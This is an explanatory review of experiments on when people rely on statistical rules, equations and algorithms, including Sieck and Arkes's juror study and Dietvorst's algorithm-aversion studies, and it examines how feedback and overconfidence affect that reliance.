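Always following the rule gives 70% correct answers. Following it in a random 70% of cases gives only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Matching the rule's success rate in this way may feel reasonable, but it lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points.

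Someone might instead oppose the rule only after it fails, and return to it as soon as it is right again. This person would oppose the rule on 30% of cases, because that is how often it fails. A single failure doesn't indicate whether the next prediction will be wrong, so these are in effect a random 30% of cases, and the person again gets about 58% correct.

Participants did better than that. By the same formula, an average of 66% correct corresponds to opposing the rule for about two students in 20, and an average of 63% to opposing it for three or four. So if people were reacting to failures, they reacted to only some of them.

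About five in six participants would see a rule that is right 70% of the time fail at least once in the first five cases. Overriding the rule could then mislead them, because someone who opposes it twice has a 51% chance of being right at least once. A participant with a theory about which students the rule gets wrong would quite often see the theory confirmed, and would need far more than 20 cases to find out that it was worthless.

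Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, tested a related idea by changing how harshly they scored the same mistakes. Participants saw a number, chose another number in response and received points. They had to work out the relationship between the two numbers, which included some chance variation. The score was

$$\text{points} = 500 - a \times (\text{error})^2$$

where *a* set the severity. With *a* = 0.01, an error of 50 earned 475 points. With *a* = 0.50, the same error cost 750 points. The researchers expected that harsh scores would give people clearer information about their errors but would also make them keep changing strategy, which hurts performance in the short run. They did find that people performed best at a medium level of severity.

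They also predicted that payment would make people search harder for a better strategy when their scores were bad. Camerer and Hogarth report the average scores from the first experiment on a common scale, where higher is better. Paid participants averaged 358 under lenient scoring, compared with 288 for unpaid participants. Under harsh scoring, the averages were 301 for paid participants and 319 for unpaid participants. The second gap is small, and Hogarth and colleagues conclude only that payment did not help under harsh scoring. Their participants also had no rule to abandon, so the experiment supports the general idea of strategy switching but doesn't show that it explains why people departed from the rule in the honours task. Hogarth and colleagues add that switching can be a good habit, since people who start with the wrong idea need to try others.

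A 1990 study by the accounting researcher Robert Ashton is closer to the honours task. According to Camerer and Hogarth, participants used three financial measures to predict companies' bond ratings, which grade how likely a company is to repay its debts. The chance to win a prize raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58 among participants without a decision aid, but lowered it from 6.38 to 6.04 among those with one. Extra effort apparently helped people who had only their own judgement but hurt those who could have relied on the aid. Among participants offered the chance to win a prize, those with the aid still did better than those without it.

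In some experiments, payment has moved people toward the best strategy. In a much simpler task, people repeatedly guess which of two events will happen next, and the best strategy is to choose the more frequent one every time. Camerer and Hogarth cite an experiment in which people chose it 70% of the time without payment, 77% with a small payment and 93% at the highest stakes. The results may differ because people in this task have only the sequence of events to study, whereas people shown a set of grades can form theories about exceptions. Neumann and colleagues also found that payment brought people slightly closer to the formula, but could not explain why. Camerer and Hogarth had already been cautious about the harmful effects of payment and suggested that researchers try to replicate them.

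### Outcome feedback when people have no rule

The idea that outcomes can mislead people was already familiar in 1986. It came from research on multiple-cue probability learning, in which a person predicts an outcome from several imperfect clues over a series of cases. Some clues predict the outcome better than others, and the person has to learn how much weight to give each. The Brunswik Society (2022), an association of judgement researchers, traces these experiments back to 1955. Experimenters may reveal the outcome after each case. They may also give "cognitive feedback", such as information on how the clues relate to the outcome, which can serve as formative feedback.

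Hammond, Summers and Deane reported in 1973 that people who learned the correct answer after each judgement did worse than people who never learned it. Sieck and Arkes cite this result along with a 1980 paper by Berndt Brehmer, who doubted that outcome feedback would help much in tasks that involve chance.

The explanation offered for the honours task would also explain how knowing the right answers could make someone less accurate here. If people change the weights they give the clues after every error, they adjust to chance as well as to the real pattern, and their judgements become less consistent.

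Another difficulty, according to Hogarth and colleagues, is that an outcome mixes information about the task with information about the person's performance. In their example, a student who gets a low mark for an essay can't tell from the mark alone whether the essay was poor or the teacher marks harshly. Similarly, a wrong prediction about an honours student could mean that the participant used a bad strategy or that this student was an exception.

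Other studies found that feedback did no harm, or even helped. In *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*, Fischer (1982) asked people to forecast the first-year college grades of 40 students from their gender, admission test scores and school grades. Learning the outcome after each forecast had no effect on performance. In Ashton's bond-rating study, feedback raised the average number of correct ratings among people without an aid from 4.64 to 5.55, almost as much as the prize did.

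Sieck and Arkes also describe an experiment by Michael Dougherty in which people studied the symptoms and diseases of either 80 or 240 fictitious patients before diagnosing 48 new ones. Those who studied more patients made more correct diagnoses but were no more confident. Participants made no predictions while learning, so they had no failed predictions to react to, and they saw many more cases than the 20 in the honours task.

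The research shows that outcome feedback can make judgement worse in tasks where chance affects the outcome, but not that it usually does. It also does not show how feedback affects reliance on a decision rule, because people who have a rule can blame it for an error, whereas people without one can respond only by changing their own judgement.

### A comparison that raised rule use

Davis and Kottemann gave people a message that made this kind of blame harder. Their 157 participants worked on a simulated production planning task. In such planning, a manager typically decides how much to make in each period, and pays for storage after making too much or loses sales after making too little. The researchers offered participants recommendations from a simple rule. Without further help, participants underestimated how useful the rule was and performed far worse than it did.

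The researchers tried two remedies. Some participants received comparative feedback, which showed their total result and what it would have been if they had used the rule. In a planning task, this might read "Your plan cost $90,000; the rule's plan would have cost $60,000" (the amounts are invented). Some participants read an explicit description of how the rule improves performance.

The comparison substantially raised people's opinion of the rule's usefulness, their use of the rule and their performance. Because ratings and use rose together, participants were probably not just being polite to the experimenters or complying without believing in the rule. The improvement in performance shows that relying more on the rule helped them.

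The description had weaker and less consistent effects. Overall, it did not significantly change people's performance or their ratings of the rule's usefulness, but it increased rule use on two measures. This increase led to better performance among people who did not receive the comparison, but not to a significant improvement among those who did.

The comparison had plausibly taught people most of what the description contained, since anyone who had seen their own plan do much worse than the rule already knew the rule was good. This doesn't explain why the description made people follow the rule without convincing them that it was more useful. They may have taken the description as a hint about what the researchers wanted, as some viewers of Neumann and colleagues' video may have done.

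Davis and Kottemann recommend the comparison as an effective and underused way to increase reliance on a rule. Where a comparison isn't feasible, they recommend a description instead. A simulation can run the same months again using the rule, but a comparison usually isn't feasible in hiring because rejected applicants leave no results to compare.

### Differences between the two experiments

The type of feedback is the most visible difference between the honours task and the production task, but there were several others.

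| | Honours task | Production task |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The true outcome after each prediction | Own performance and the rule's, as a total |
| The rule's individual failures | Visible one by one | Hidden in the total |
| Information about the rule in advance | Its accuracy, 70% | Its benefits, for some participants only |
| The rule's advantage over participants | A few percentage points | Very large |
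| Effect of feedback on rule use | Lower | Higher |

People in the honours task had to keep score themselves, whereas Davis and Kottemann kept score for their participants. This difference might mean that showing people totals increases their reliance on an aid, while showing them single outcomes reduces it. Thiele and colleagues' case-by-case comparison had no detectable effect, which falls between those two results.

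However, the participants also started with different beliefs about the rule. People in the honours task knew its accuracy from the beginning, so they could learn little from the outcomes except vivid examples of its failures. People in the production task underrated the rule until the comparison corrected their view. The same comparison might have had less effect on people who already had a realistic opinion of the rule.

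People may also have felt more competent at judging honours students than at scheduling production. Anyone who has been to school has some idea of what an honours student's grades look like, but most people know little about production schedules. The baseball results suggest that people who know a subject rely on a rule less. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give both kinds of feedback in both tasks, and neither team did that.

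The size of the rule's advantage could matter as much as the format of the message. Suppose Arkes and colleagues had shown each participant a total at the end, and one participant had overridden the rule for two of the 20 students. Each override has a 70% chance of being wrong, so there is a 49% chance that both are wrong and the total shows the rule ahead. There is a 42% chance of a tie, with one override right and the other wrong, and a 9% chance that the participant comes out ahead. The same person would need about 200 students, and 20 overrides, before the total showed the rule ahead 95% of the time.

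## Predicting jurors' opinions with a statistical equation

The baseball results only suggested that overconfidence makes people neglect decision aids. A better test is to lower people's overconfidence and see whether they rely on an aid more. Sieck and Arkes tried this in three experiments, but the first two failed to lower overconfidence. In the third, people who answered questions about their own confidence and accuracy then consulted a statistical equation much more often than people who did not answer them.

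Sieck and Arkes wanted to explain people's neglect of decision aids, which can be extreme. They cite a formula for diagnosing acute heart disease that doctors in one emergency room used for only 2.8% of patients once its use became voluntary. In another study, 96% of American emergency doctors knew a simple rule for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% claimed to use it always or most of the time.

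The hypothesis assumes that people decide whether to use an aid partly by comparing its accuracy with their own. If so, people who overrate themselves will reject aids that would help them, and correcting their view of themselves should increase reliance. But people may also avoid aids for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An auditor may feel that leaving a rating to an equation would be neglecting their duty, and a doctor may find formulas dehumanising. If those are the real reasons, people who learn that they are less accurate than they thought will still avoid the aid and give a different reason for doing so.

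### The jury task

Participants played new lawyers whose boss was testing how well they could judge potential jurors. They predicted whether each juror supported letting terminally ill patients end their own lives, and stated how likely each prediction was to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). The jurors were real people who had answered the 1993 General Social Survey, an American opinion survey. Participants saw each juror's age, party affiliation, alcohol use, attendance at religious services and opinion of premarital sex.

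Sieck and Arkes used 286 of the survey's respondents to build an equation that gives the probability *p* of a "yes":

$$p = \frac{e^Y}{1+e^Y}$$

$$Y = 0.31 - 0.02A - 0.26P - 0.37C + 0.21R + 0.63S + 0.30PC - 0.27CR$$

*A* is age in years. *P* runs from 0 (strong Democrat) to 6 (strong Republican), and *C* is 1 for drinkers and 2 for abstainers. *R* runs from 0 (never attends services) to 8 (several times a week), and *S* from 1 (premarital sex is always wrong) to 4 (not wrong at all). For a 40-year-old Democrat (*P* = 1) who drinks, rarely attends services (*R* = 2) and sees nothing wrong with premarital sex, *Y* is 1.58 and the probability of a "yes" is 83%. In the last two terms, the weight of one fact depends on another. For example, each step up in religious attendance lowers *Y* by 0.06 for drinkers but by 0.33 for abstainers.

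The equation correctly predicted the answers of 77% of the people whose data the researchers used to build it, and 74% of 184 new people. Such a drop is normal because an equation partly fits the quirks of the data used to build it. Always predicting "yes" would have been right for 60% of the new people, and predicting from their opinion of premarital sex alone would have been right for 70%.

Participants with access to the equation learned that it was 77% accurate and might be slightly less accurate for new people. For each juror, they could click a button to see the equation's answer and the probability that it was correct. The clicks directly recorded how often participants consulted the equation.

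Each experiment had two blocks. In the first, participants practiced, and some received feedback. In the second, they were tested on 60 more jurors, and nobody received feedback. The researchers compared the groups on this test, so they were looking for effects that lasted after the feedback stopped.

### Outcome feedback on 120 jurors

In Experiment 1, 114 psychology students judged 120 jurors in the first block. About half of them learned each juror's real opinion after making their prediction. About half of each group had access to the equation in both blocks. In the test block, the four groups did as follows:

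| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equation, no feedback | 76% | 61% | 15 points |
| No equation, outcome feedback | 75% | 62% | 13 points |
| Equation, no feedback | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| Equation, outcome feedback | 76% | 65% | 11 points |

People in the top row were 76% confident on average, which amounts to expecting about 46 correct answers out of 60. They got about 37 right, barely more than they would have by answering "yes" every time.

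Learning 120 real answers did not significantly change people's confidence, accuracy or overconfidence, and it did not increase their reliance on the equation. People who received feedback viewed the equation for 30% of the test jurors, compared with 43% for people who didn't. This difference wasn't significant, but the comparison involved only 59 people. If viewing varied between people as much as it did in Experiment 2, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 33 percentage points to a rise of about 7, so the result is compatible with a substantial drop but not with a large increase.

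After the test, participants with access to the equation estimated how often they and the equation had each been right when they disagreed. The program made the two percentages add up to 100, since only one side could be right. People without feedback thought they had been right 61% of the time, and people with feedback 49%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups. Part of this error is understandable, because participants had not looked at the equation for most jurors and had to guess for which jurors they had disagreed with it.

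Outcome feedback made these overall estimates significantly more modest, but it did not make people less sure about individual jurors. Sieck and Arkes suggest that a single case can bring to mind a compelling theory, such as how a very religious non-drinker must feel about assisted suicide. When people look back over a long series of cases, no single such theory applies.

### Matching without looking

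Participants with access to the equation gave the same answer as the equation for 80% of jurors. Participants who had the same five facts but did not know the equation existed still matched it for 75%. Access to the equation therefore changed the answer for only about five jurors in 100, a barely significant difference (p = .047).

The hiring experiment by Thiele and colleagues had no such baseline. A small change in how often people match the equation can still matter. Someone who matches it 80% of the time disagrees with it on 12 of the 60 test jurors. If they are right in 25% of those disagreements, they are right about three jurors and the equation is right about nine. Following the equation every time would give them six more correct answers and raise their accuracy from 65% to 75%, close to the equation's 74% on all the new cases.

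### A graph and a recurring question

The students in Experiment 1 may not have cared about doing well, so for Experiment 2 the researchers paid 148 students and university employees $10 each. All participants received outcome feedback on 120 jurors and could use the equation throughout. The researchers then tested two additions, separately and together.

One was calibration feedback. Before the test block, some participants saw bar graphs of their average confidence and their percentage of correct answers. One graph covered all jurors, one covered jurors on whom they had matched the equation, and one covered jurors on whom they had disagreed with it. For each graph, they had to indicate whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, which meant that their average confidence was within 3 points of their percentage correct.

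The graphs had no significant effect on confidence, accuracy or use of the equation. This surprised Sieck and Arkes, because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had improved people's calibration in 1980 by giving them intensive feedback after 200 judgements. Sieck and Arkes suggest that some participants may have dismissed the first block as an unusually tricky set of jurors, and that others may have ignored the graphs.

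The other addition was a prompt to review disagreements. After every 40 jurors in the first block, some participants answered yes or no to whether they had been right at least half the time when their predictions differed from the equation's. Nobody told them whether their answer was correct. In the test block, these participants viewed the equation for about 44% of jurors, compared with 28% for the others (p = .014). Their predictions also matched the equation's slightly more often (85% compared with 81%), though the difference was not quite significant (p = .077), and their accuracy hardly changed.

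The prompt in effect required people to judge whether they predicted better than the equation. To do this properly, they had to look at the equation's predictions and keep score, which would let them compare their own performance with the equation's. Yet they don't seem to have concluded that the equation was better. At the end, they still thought they had been right in almost half of their disagreements with it, as did people who had never seen the prompt. Their confidence was also no lower at the end of the first block.

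Sieck and Arkes therefore doubt that the prompt worked by reducing overconfidence. They think it more likely that people often looked at the equation during practice to answer the question, and that it became familiar and more acceptable to them. If so, an employer could increase use of an aid by getting people to look at it regularly, without changing their confidence in their own judgment. This would help little, though, if people continued to override the aid.

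### Answering questions from memory

Experiment 3 made the calibration feedback harder to ignore. The 75 participants, all psychology students, first judged 60 jurors without the equation and without learning any of the correct answers. Then 38 of them saw a graph of their average confidence and percentage correct. They had to enter both figures from memory, say whether they had been over- or underconfident, and work out how much to raise or lower their confidence. They could go back to the graph, but they could not continue until all their answers were correct. The other 37 received no feedback. Everyone could use the equation in the test block.

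| Result in the test block | No feedback | Calibration feedback with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Matched the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Correct | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

The differences in viewing (p = .023), matching (p = .002), accuracy and overconfidence were all significant. The gain in accuracy is about what one would expect from the gain in matching. When the equation and a participant disagreed, the equation was right at least three times as often, so nine more matches per 100 jurors should produce four or five more correct answers.

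Participants received this feedback on their own judgement before they saw the equation, so the graph could not have shown them that the equation was more accurate or that they judged badly when they disagreed with it. They relied on the equation more after learning only that they were less accurate than they had believed.

Thiele and colleagues also told people about their own errors, with no detectable effect. But their participants received a separate error for each candidate and did not have to do anything with it, whereas the jury participants received one total and had to work out what it meant. The total was also in the same units as the equation's accuracy, so someone who had just typed that they were right 57% of the time could immediately compare that with the 77% reported for the equation. The feedback may have worked because people could combine it with the description of the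 aid. If so, it would have less effect when the aid's accuracy is unknown.

People who received the feedback also seem to have accepted the equation's predictions more often when they saw them. Suppose that, without the equation, both groups would have matched it for 75% of jurors, as people did in Experiment 1. The group without feedback viewed the equation's prediction for 48% of jurors, so they would have seen about 12 disagreements per 100 jurors. They matched the equation on only three more jurors per 100 than the baseline, so they switched to its prediction in about a quarter of those disagreements. The group with feedback would have seen about 17 disagreements and switched in 12, or about 70%. These figures are rough, because the baseline comes from other people and participants may have viewed predictions for the jurors they found hardest. But more frequent viewing alone would not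 explain such a large rise in matching.

### Did lower confidence cause the change?

Sieck and Arkes conclude that reducing overconfidence made people rely on the equation more, but the table doesn't show this directly. Average confidence in the test block was 74% in both groups. The feedback group was less overconfident only because it was more accurate, and it was more accurate because it followed the equation more. In the test data, the lower overconfidence is therefore a result of greater reliance and can't also be its cause.

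The researchers had expected that confidence might not differ, because people who view the equation also see its probability of being correct, which averaged about 75%, and may adopt it as their own confidence level. They therefore separately tested about 54 people who never had the equation. Average confidence was 71.1% with the feedback and 74.6% without it, while accuracy was similar (57.7% and 56.1%). This is the only evidence that the feedback lowered confidence, and it is fairly weak, because the p value of .039 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A standard two-tailed test would give about .08.

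The fall was also small. People in the check were overconfident by about 18 points without the feedback and about 13 with it. A 3.5-point drop in confidence seems too little to explain why people viewed the equation for 20 points more of the jurors. Perhaps confidence in single predictions is the wrong thing to measure. A person may accept that they are right only 57% of the time overall, and decide to get help, while still feeling 70% sure about each juror. But participants' estimates at the end don't fit this explanation very well. The feedback group thought they had been right in 54% of their disagreements with the equation, not significantly less than the other group's 61%. The true figures were 20% and 25%.

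Familiarity with the equation probably explains the result of Experiment 2, but it can't explain the result of Experiment 3, because neither group had access to the equation during practice. A more serious problem is that only the feedback group answered questions. People in that group had to state how far they should correct their confidence, and the experimenters then offered them help. Some may have consulted the equation because the experimenters seemed to want them to, or because answering the questions made them more careful. A group that answered equally demanding questions about something else would have separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of being questioned.

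A recent experiment shows that feedback with prompts for reflection can change how people use an aid even when the feedback is not about calibration. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) recruited 704 people to practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant. Some regularly received a message that described how much help they had requested, explained what this meant for their skills and prompted them to reflect on their understanding. The message encouraged them to rely less on the assistant, and it roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer.

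The jury experiment was also small. The 95% intervals calculated from the published test statistics are about 3 to 37 points for the increase in viewing and about 3 to 15 points for the increase in matching. The gain in accuracy could be as small as half a point or as large as 6 points. The feedback probably increased reliance, but its effect could be much smaller than the reported averages.

It is also unclear why this feedback worked when the graphs in Experiment 2 did not. The obvious difference is the questions from memory, but the timing also changed. In Experiment 2, people saw the graphs after predicting the opinions of 120 jurors with the equation available, so they had already gotten used to using or ignoring it. In Experiment 3, they first encountered the equation just after learning how inaccurate they were, before they had formed either habit.

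### Later tests of the idea

No direct replication of Experiment 3 appears to exist. The closest test is in *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), where participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. First, 57 participants judged 20 practice cases. After each one, they learned the right answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, and at the end they saw a summary graph. Another 60 skipped this session. Everyone then judged 20 cases, first alone and then with the answer and confidence level of an AI model that was right 75% of the time.

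The feedback improved calibration but did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. People who received it did side more often with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final answers were also wrong less often when the AI was right, which Ma and colleagues count as a reduction in under-reliance. However, that number also falls when people get better at the task, and the feedback group had seen 20 extra cases with the answers. They were right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, so they had no reason to rely more on a model that was right 75% of the time. This is compatible with the jury result, because the jury participants' own predictions were more than 10 points less accurate than the equation's.

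Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, gave 159 people similar feedback in a similar task. They classed people as overconfident if their confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than 5 points. Among the 53 people who then continued without AI, 42 were overconfident during the feedback session and 44 afterwards. Among another 53 who saw an AI's advice after giving their own answer, the number fell from 49 to 25. Cau and Spano attribute this fall to people adopting the AI's answers and confidence levels. Overconfidence also fell in the jury data as people followed the equation. Because everyone received the feedback, Cau and Spano's experiment can't show whether feedback increased reliance.

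*Knowing About Knowing* used logic puzzles to test the link between self-assessment and reliance on an AI. Among 249 participants, those who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged their score correctly. Overrating oneself may reduce reliance, but the relationship could also run the other way, because the scores included the AI's help. The AI was right more often than the participants were, so people who ignored its advice tended to score lower, which made their estimates more likely to be too high.

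A tutorial in the same experiment gave some participants the correct answers to four puzzles and explained their mistakes. Afterwards, people who had misjudged their scores estimated them more accurately. Those who had overestimated themselves switched to the AI's answer in 36% of disagreements, up from 31%, but the increase was not significant. The tutorial may not account for all of the improvement in self-assessment, because people selected for badly misjudging their score on one set of six puzzles will usually misjudge the next by less.

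## Forecasting after seeing an algorithm's errors

In the jury experiment, people who learned how often they were wrong relied more on an equation they had not yet seen. Learning how often an aid is wrong can make people rely on it less. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its forecasts and the results bet on it less often than people who knew nothing about its record. In most of the studies, this was true even of people who had seen the model forecast better than they did.

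### Choosing whom to bet on

In Study 1, 361 people at a university laboratory played the role of MBA admissions officers. They read facts about real former applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and forecast each one's success as a percentile among classmates. The measure of success combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years later. The researchers told everyone that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model from data on hundreds of past students.

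The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first made 15 practice forecasts and saw each applicant's true percentile (own-accuracy feedback, in this report's terms). The second made no forecasts but saw the model's forecasts and the true percentiles (aid-accuracy feedback). The third made forecasts and saw them side by side with the model's forecasts and the true percentiles (case-by-case comparative feedback). The control group skipped the practice and received no feedback.

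The next stage had ten forecasts, each of which paid $1 if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, participants had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten. They couldn't change this choice later, and they saw no results during the stage that they could learn from.

The other studies varied this plan:

- In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers varied how they paid for accuracy.
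- In Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 online workers, the task was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants had ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast.
- In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a participant from Study 1, whose practice phase they had watched.

Study 3b repeated Study 3a exactly, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results and the researchers wanted to rule out chance.

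The model forecast better than people in both tasks, but by very different margins. Its forecasts correlated .53 with the MBA students' results, compared with .16 for people's forecasts. For airline passengers, the correlations were .92 for the model and .69 for people. Study 1 participants who saw both sets of forecasts missed by 26.7 percentiles on average, and the model missed by 23.1. In Study 3b, people missed by 8.3 ranks and the model by 4.4.

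### The share who chose the model

Two chapters of online teaching material on experiments, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, recalculate Studies 1 and 3b from the researchers' data. These are the shares who bet on the model:

| Seen during practice | Study 1 (MBA students) | Study 3b (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
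| Own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| Model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing the model's forecasts lowered the share of people who chose the model by 40 percentage points in Study 1 (95% interval 30 to 49) and by 14 points in Study 3b (95% interval 8 to 21). In the other two studies with a comparison group, the published tests imply that people who saw both the model's and a human's forecasts chose the model less often than people who had not seen the model's. The difference was about 13 points in Study 3a and 23 points in Study 4.

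Seeing their own errors made no clear difference to people's choices. Even when people also saw the model's errors, seeing their own did not make them more likely to choose the model, although comparing the two should in theory favour the better forecaster.

Misleading comparisons explain little of the result, though they may have affected some people. Over only 15 applicants, luck can hide a small advantage, and in Study 1 only 61 of the 90 people who saw both the model's and a human's forecasts saw the model do better on average. Across all five studies, however, 610 of 741 such people (82%) saw the model do better. The published tests imply that even among the 61 in Study 1 who saw this, only 19 (31%) bet on the model, compared with 64% of people who had never seen it forecast. In Study 3b the figures were 45% and 57%. The difference was also significant in Study 4, but not in Study 3a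 (p = .11).

People were more likely to bet on the model if they had seen it win than if they had seen it lose, but they were most likely to bet on it if they had not seen it perform at all. Among those who had seen it perform but not win, only two of 29 people in Study 1 and three of 25 in Study 3b bet on it.

### What people learned about the model

After the paid forecasts, participants in Study 1 estimated how often the model's forecasts and their own fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. The last row gives the actual figures, derived from the bonuses each method would have earned.

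| Seen during practice | Estimate for the model | Estimate for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 37% |
| Own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| Model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual* | *18%* | *14%* |

People who had not seen the MBA model's forecasts expected them to be close more than twice as often as they were. Seeing the model perform brought estimates nearer to the truth, so some of the loss of confidence was justified. The model was a poor forecaster in absolute terms. If the applicants' true percentiles ranged evenly from 0 to 100, someone who answered "50" every time would miss by 25 points on average, only about 2 more than the model.

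The participants' own forecasts were slightly worse than answering "50" every time. Most of them needed to learn that the task was very hard and that the model was less bad at it than they were. Those who saw only the model's forecasts concluded that they would do better themselves. Those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own still rated the model a little higher than themselves, but fewer than a quarter of them had bet on it.

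The airline model made smaller errors, typically placing a state within four or five ranks of its actual position out of 50. This may be why watching it perform reduced people's reliance on it less, though the two studies also differed in their participants and payments.

### Forgiving one's own mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the results to a double standard. They argue that people accept their own errors as normal, but expect machines to be nearly perfect and treat an error as proof that something is wrong with the machine. For example, a driver who loses 20 minutes by choosing a bad route will usually shrug it off, but may stop using a satnav that makes the same mistake.

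In Study 3b, people without practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states at exactly the right rank, but it placed only six correctly. They expected to get 17 right themselves, while people actually got about two.

In all four studies with a comparison group, people who had watched the model forecast also reported less confidence in it. Seeing their own forecasts never significantly lowered people's confidence in themselves. Seeing another participant's forecasts in Study 4 did lower their confidence in that participant, so people may be more forgiving of themselves than of humans in general. When people had equal confidence in the model and the human, most bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model forecast.

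But people also became less confident in their own forecasts after seeing their mistakes. In Study 3b, those who had seen only their own forecasts expected to get about eight states exactly right, half as many as the control group expected. People who had seen only the model's forecasts lowered their estimate for the model from 30 to 15. In Study 1, people's estimate of how often they came close fell from 37% to 27% after they saw their own results. Their lower confidence in themselves did not lead them to choose the model.

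People could react this way because they believe that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven experiments that this belief is partly why people avoid algorithmic advice. Participants in the 2015 studies likewise rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this can see their own errors as part of learning while expecting the model's to continue.

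Participants' forecasts in the MBA task barely improved after practice, despite the hope that they would. In Study 2, their forecasts were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards.

### Preferring a chance of a near-perfect forecast

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) later proposed an explanation that doesn't require people to judge machines more harshly. Their paper, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, argues that each further point of error bothers people less than the one before. A forecast that misses by 5 feels much worse than a perfect one, but a miss of 45 feels hardly any worse than a miss of 40. If so, people should like a method that is sometimes almost exactly right, even if its other forecasts are terrible.

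Suppose a person's dissatisfaction with a forecast is the square root of its error, so that dissatisfaction grows more and more slowly as the error increases. Over two forecasts, a steady method misses by 10 both times, and an erratic one misses by 0 and then by 24.

| | Errors | Average error | Total dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady method | 10 and 10 | 10 | √10 + √10 ≈ 6.3 |
| Erratic method | 0 and 24 | 12 | √0 + √24 ≈ 4.9 |

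This person prefers the erratic method even though its average error is larger. They would keep preferring it until the bad miss reached 40, since √40 is also about 6.3. The erratic method's average error would then be 20, twice that of the steady one. The square root is only an illustration, and a different curve would change the point at which the person switches.

In an unpredictable task, the best possible algorithm often works like the steady method. It can't predict which applicants will do surprisingly well, so its forecasts stay near the middle, where they avoid the worst errors but are seldom exactly right. A person who makes bolder guesses will be badly wrong more often but will occasionally be exactly right. In nine experiments with 4,820 people, Dietvorst and Bharti found the diminishing sensitivity they expected and showed that unpredictability made people less willing to use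 even the best possible algorithm. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts in return for a better chance of very good ones.

This preference is sometimes sensible. Participants in Study 1 earned nothing for a forecast whether it missed by 6 percentiles or by 60, so one who cared only about money should have looked for the method that most often came close.

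The model would have earned people $1.78 on average over the ten forecasts, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. In Study 3b, every group also expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, watching it forecast reduced the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%. Diminishing sensitivity can help explain why people avoid algorithms in uncertain fields, but it doesn't fully explain why fewer people choose an algorithm after seeing it perform.

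In another of Dietvorst's studies, which Chicago Booth describes in a separate article, participants who had learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this as people treating human judgement as the default and asking whether an algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. On this view, a model's record will put people off whenever it falls short of what they had hoped for, and their own worse record will do little to change that.

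### Replications and related tests

*Replication report resources*, another chapter of the teaching material, identifies one close replication of the drop in betting on the model. In 2021 Jung and Seiter repeated Study 3b and found a similar drop, about 14 percentage points. The chapter identifies no close replication of the much larger effect in Study 1, so 14 points is the safer figure to expect elsewhere.

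Recent meta-analyses address related questions. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, while *AI aversion or appreciation* examines people's preferences between AI and humans more generally.

It is clearer that errors put people off algorithms than that people punish algorithms more than human advisers for the same error. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments that support the second claim. In a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, bad advice reduced the weight people gave to later advice much more when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes found the same pattern in financial forecasting in 2022.

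In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine losing out on plane tickets, a winter jacket and shares. Some imagined following bad advice and others imagined rejecting good advice, from either an AI algorithm or a human expert. Overall, participants were more willing to use the expert again than the algorithm, but those who imagined following bad advice did not show the extra reluctance towards the algorithm that the researchers had predicted. However, participants only read about the outcomes. They did not see a record of forecasts or lose any money.

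### A single choice for all forecasts

The 2015 studies used random assignment, so watching the model clearly changed people's choices, but it is less clear which part of the experience did so. Participants saw the model's successes as well as its failures, and they learned for the first time how accurate it was. No group received only the average error or saw a model that never failed. The studies therefore can't separate a reaction to vivid mistakes from disappointment at a poor overall record.

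The choice was also all or nothing, so it measured delegation, the most demanding form of reliance. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Thiele and colleagues, whose hiring managers received the same combinations of error figures but could choose how much to use the formula.

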